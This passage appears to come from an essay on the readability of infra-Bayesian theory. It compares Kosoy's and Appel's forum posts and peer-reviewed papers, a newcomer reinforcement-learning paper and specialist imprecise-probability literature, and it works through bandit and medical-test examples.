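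The algorithm treats each hypothesis as a bettor whose wealth shows how much the algorithm trusts it. It first combines the bettors' views into one market forecast m. A bettor then backs the distribution μ in its own set that is closest to m. After outcome o, the algorithm multiplies the bettor's wealth by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(o)}{m(o)}}+1-\sum_{x}\sqrt{\mu(x)\,m(x)}.$$

Suppose the market gives heads a probability of 0.5 and a bettor believes the probability is between 0.6 and 0.9. The bettor backs 0.6, and its wealth is multiplied by about 1.10 after heads and 0.90 after tails. These average to 1, so it gains nothing in the long run if the market is right. A bettor whose interval includes 0.5 can back the market's forecast, which leaves its wealth unchanged. This is how the algorithm deals with incomplete hypotheses. For example, a bettor whose only hypothesis is that every second bit is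 zero would win money on those bits and lose none on the others.

The calculation uses only square roots and might have answered one of the reader's questions. But the reader was working from the announcement, so the exchange doesn't show how easy the paper's first 13 pages are to read.

### Two names for the same work

Neither academic title includes the term "infra-Bayesian", which is in the titles of both forum announcements. The thesis and article call the theory "imprecise", and the 2025 paper calls it "robust". Murphy is now called "nature" or "the adversary". The symbol □ from the posts is still used, but with the meaning it has in Gelb's introduction.

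Kosoy gave a technical reason for the first change of wording. Her algorithm's guarantee holds for the worst hypothesis in the class, with no prior over hypotheses, so she thought the work was not "Bayesian" in any non-trivial sense. She gave no such reason in her announcement of the 2025 paper, where she put "infra-Bayesian" in brackets after "robust". The authors may also have chosen words their audience would know.

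The paper's emphasis also differs from the forum's. On the forum, Kosoy called it remarkable that the 2025 algorithm forms its beliefs much as logical induction does, and thought this showed that both theories were on the right track. The abstract instead describes regret bounds, which suits learning theorists, but an alignment researcher who read only the abstract would miss the connection to logical induction.

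The academic papers use standard vocabulary, so a specialist can start reading them without a glossary, which was never possible with the forum posts. But their labels are inconsistent. A search for "imprecise bandits" could easily miss the papers on "robust" bandits, and neither group's titles indicate that the forum posts exist.

### What refereeing can show

Two of the papers passed peer review. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published Kosoy's article in July 2025, after a revision, and the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory accepted Appel and Kosoy's paper. The referees' reports don't seem to be public, so their opinion of the writing is unknown. Acceptance shows that they found the results correct and interesting enough, but a very dense paper can meet that standard in learning theory.

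A commenter on the thesis announcement argued that work that is never formally published is often worse because it gets no feedback from reviewers, and that it also fails to attract other researchers in the area. The second point may matter more here. The journal version compares its results with four earlier lines of work on bandits and games, so a specialist can see at once what is new, which readers of the sequence often could not do.

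### A paper by newcomers

Neither Kosoy nor Appel co-wrote the reinforcement learning paper by Aryal and colleagues, so it is a better test of whether outsiders can use the theory. It has 14 co-first authors from universities in several countries and a mentor, Paul Rapoport. SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, supported the work, and a workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted it.

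For the theory, they cite the 2020 introduction, *Basic Inframeasure Theory* and two parts of Gelb's sequence. Gelb leaves out the update rule, so they needed the older posts for it. Their program also relies on the result about minimal points in *Basic Inframeasure Theory*. Evidently, people other than the theory's developers can use its hardest introductory post to write a working program. But they had a mentor, so their success is only weak evidence that someone reading alone could do the same.

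Their first test of Knightian uncertainty has two arms. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step, so past results don't help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4 a step. At worst it loses an average of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 a step compared with the better arm, whereas an agent that always pulls the first arm can lose 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Each Bayesian agent in the test starts out certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

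In a second experiment, the agent can learn. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the arm that gives the reward more often also occasionally loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm gives the reward more often, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The table compares its final regret with that of a Bayesian agent that always takes the option with the highest expected value.

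| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian who assumes 0.99 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian who assumes 0.01 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian who assumes 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian whose prior is badly wrong, and exactly as well as one whose prior is right. When the world is almost certainly safe, its caution leads to much higher regret. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to the regret, so a median regret of 39.6 means 99 such pulls, compared with one for the Bayesian. In both settings, the agent acts much like a Bayesian who is nearly sure that the world is risky.

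These results support the claim in the paper's title, which is only about worst-case robustness. They are also easy to understand, and a reader can check the main numbers by hand. Few of the earlier texts explain so directly what the theory is for and what its drawbacks are. However, the agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps, unlike the √N growth in Kosoy's theorem.

### How specialists write about credal sets

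Infra-Bayesian papers can be compared with research on imprecise probability outside alignment, some of which is very hard to read. *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) uses domain theory, which describes how a computation can approach an exact answer through better and better partial ones. The second paragraph of the introduction restricts the paper to "second-countable locally compact sober topological spaces", and the first numerical example is on page 7 of 26.

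That example and the later ones are clear about their purpose. In one, between 1% and 5% of people have a disease. A test detects it in 85% to 95% of those who have it, and correctly clears 90% to 99% of those who don't. After a positive result, the lowest possible probability of disease comes from the rarest disease and the least accurate test:

$$\frac{0.01\times0.85}{0.01\times0.85+0.99\times0.10}\approx 0.079.$$

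The opposite extremes give 0.833. The midpoint of every range gives 0.336, but that single figure doesn't show how little anyone knows. A reader who skipped all the topology could still follow this calculation.

Another of Edalat and colleagues' examples would confuse anyone who checked it. It uses two distributions that mirror each other around 1/2 and two events that are symmetric around 1/2, so the distributions must agree on the probability of each event. But the probabilities they list are 0.525 and 0.498 for one event and 0.085 and 0.410 for the other. With the correct values, the lower end of their final interval is about 0.22 instead of 0.371. Appel's sign convention caused similar confusion, so academic papers can confuse careful readers too.

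Specialist papers can also be brief. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) takes a few lines to define credal sets and their worst-case values for a finite number of outcomes, and states that the worst-case values determine the set. In the umbrella example, a ticket that pays 1 when it rains has a worst-case value of 0.10, so the probability of rain is at least 0.10. A ticket that pays 1 when it stays dry has a worst-case value of 0.75, so the probability of rain is at most 0.25. Together, the two values determine the whole interval. This is the simplest case of the duality that takes several pages in *Basic Inframeasure Theory*, where it has to cover sa-measures and infinitely many outcomes.

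Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, introduce the subject even more plainly, as replacing a single distribution with a convex set of them. They describe an imprecise coin flip as a variable whose weight a program leaves free. They then move on to graded monads and binary decision diagrams, which may be familiar to functional programmers but will be new to most other readers. All of these papers explain credal sets in a sentence or two, and the hard part is what each research field adds to them. An alignment researcher without the right background would probably find Edalat and colleagues at least as difficult as the infra-Bayesian posts.

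The comparison unfairly favors the specialists in one respect, because Edalat and colleagues leave sequential decisions for future work. They update every distribution in the credal set separately and report the range of results. The same rule made the agent in the coin example abandon its plan, but it does no harm in the medical example, where nobody has to keep to an earlier plan. Other specialists don't treat the question of how to update as settled either. According to *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025), no single operation deserves to be called "the" update of an imprecise probability model.
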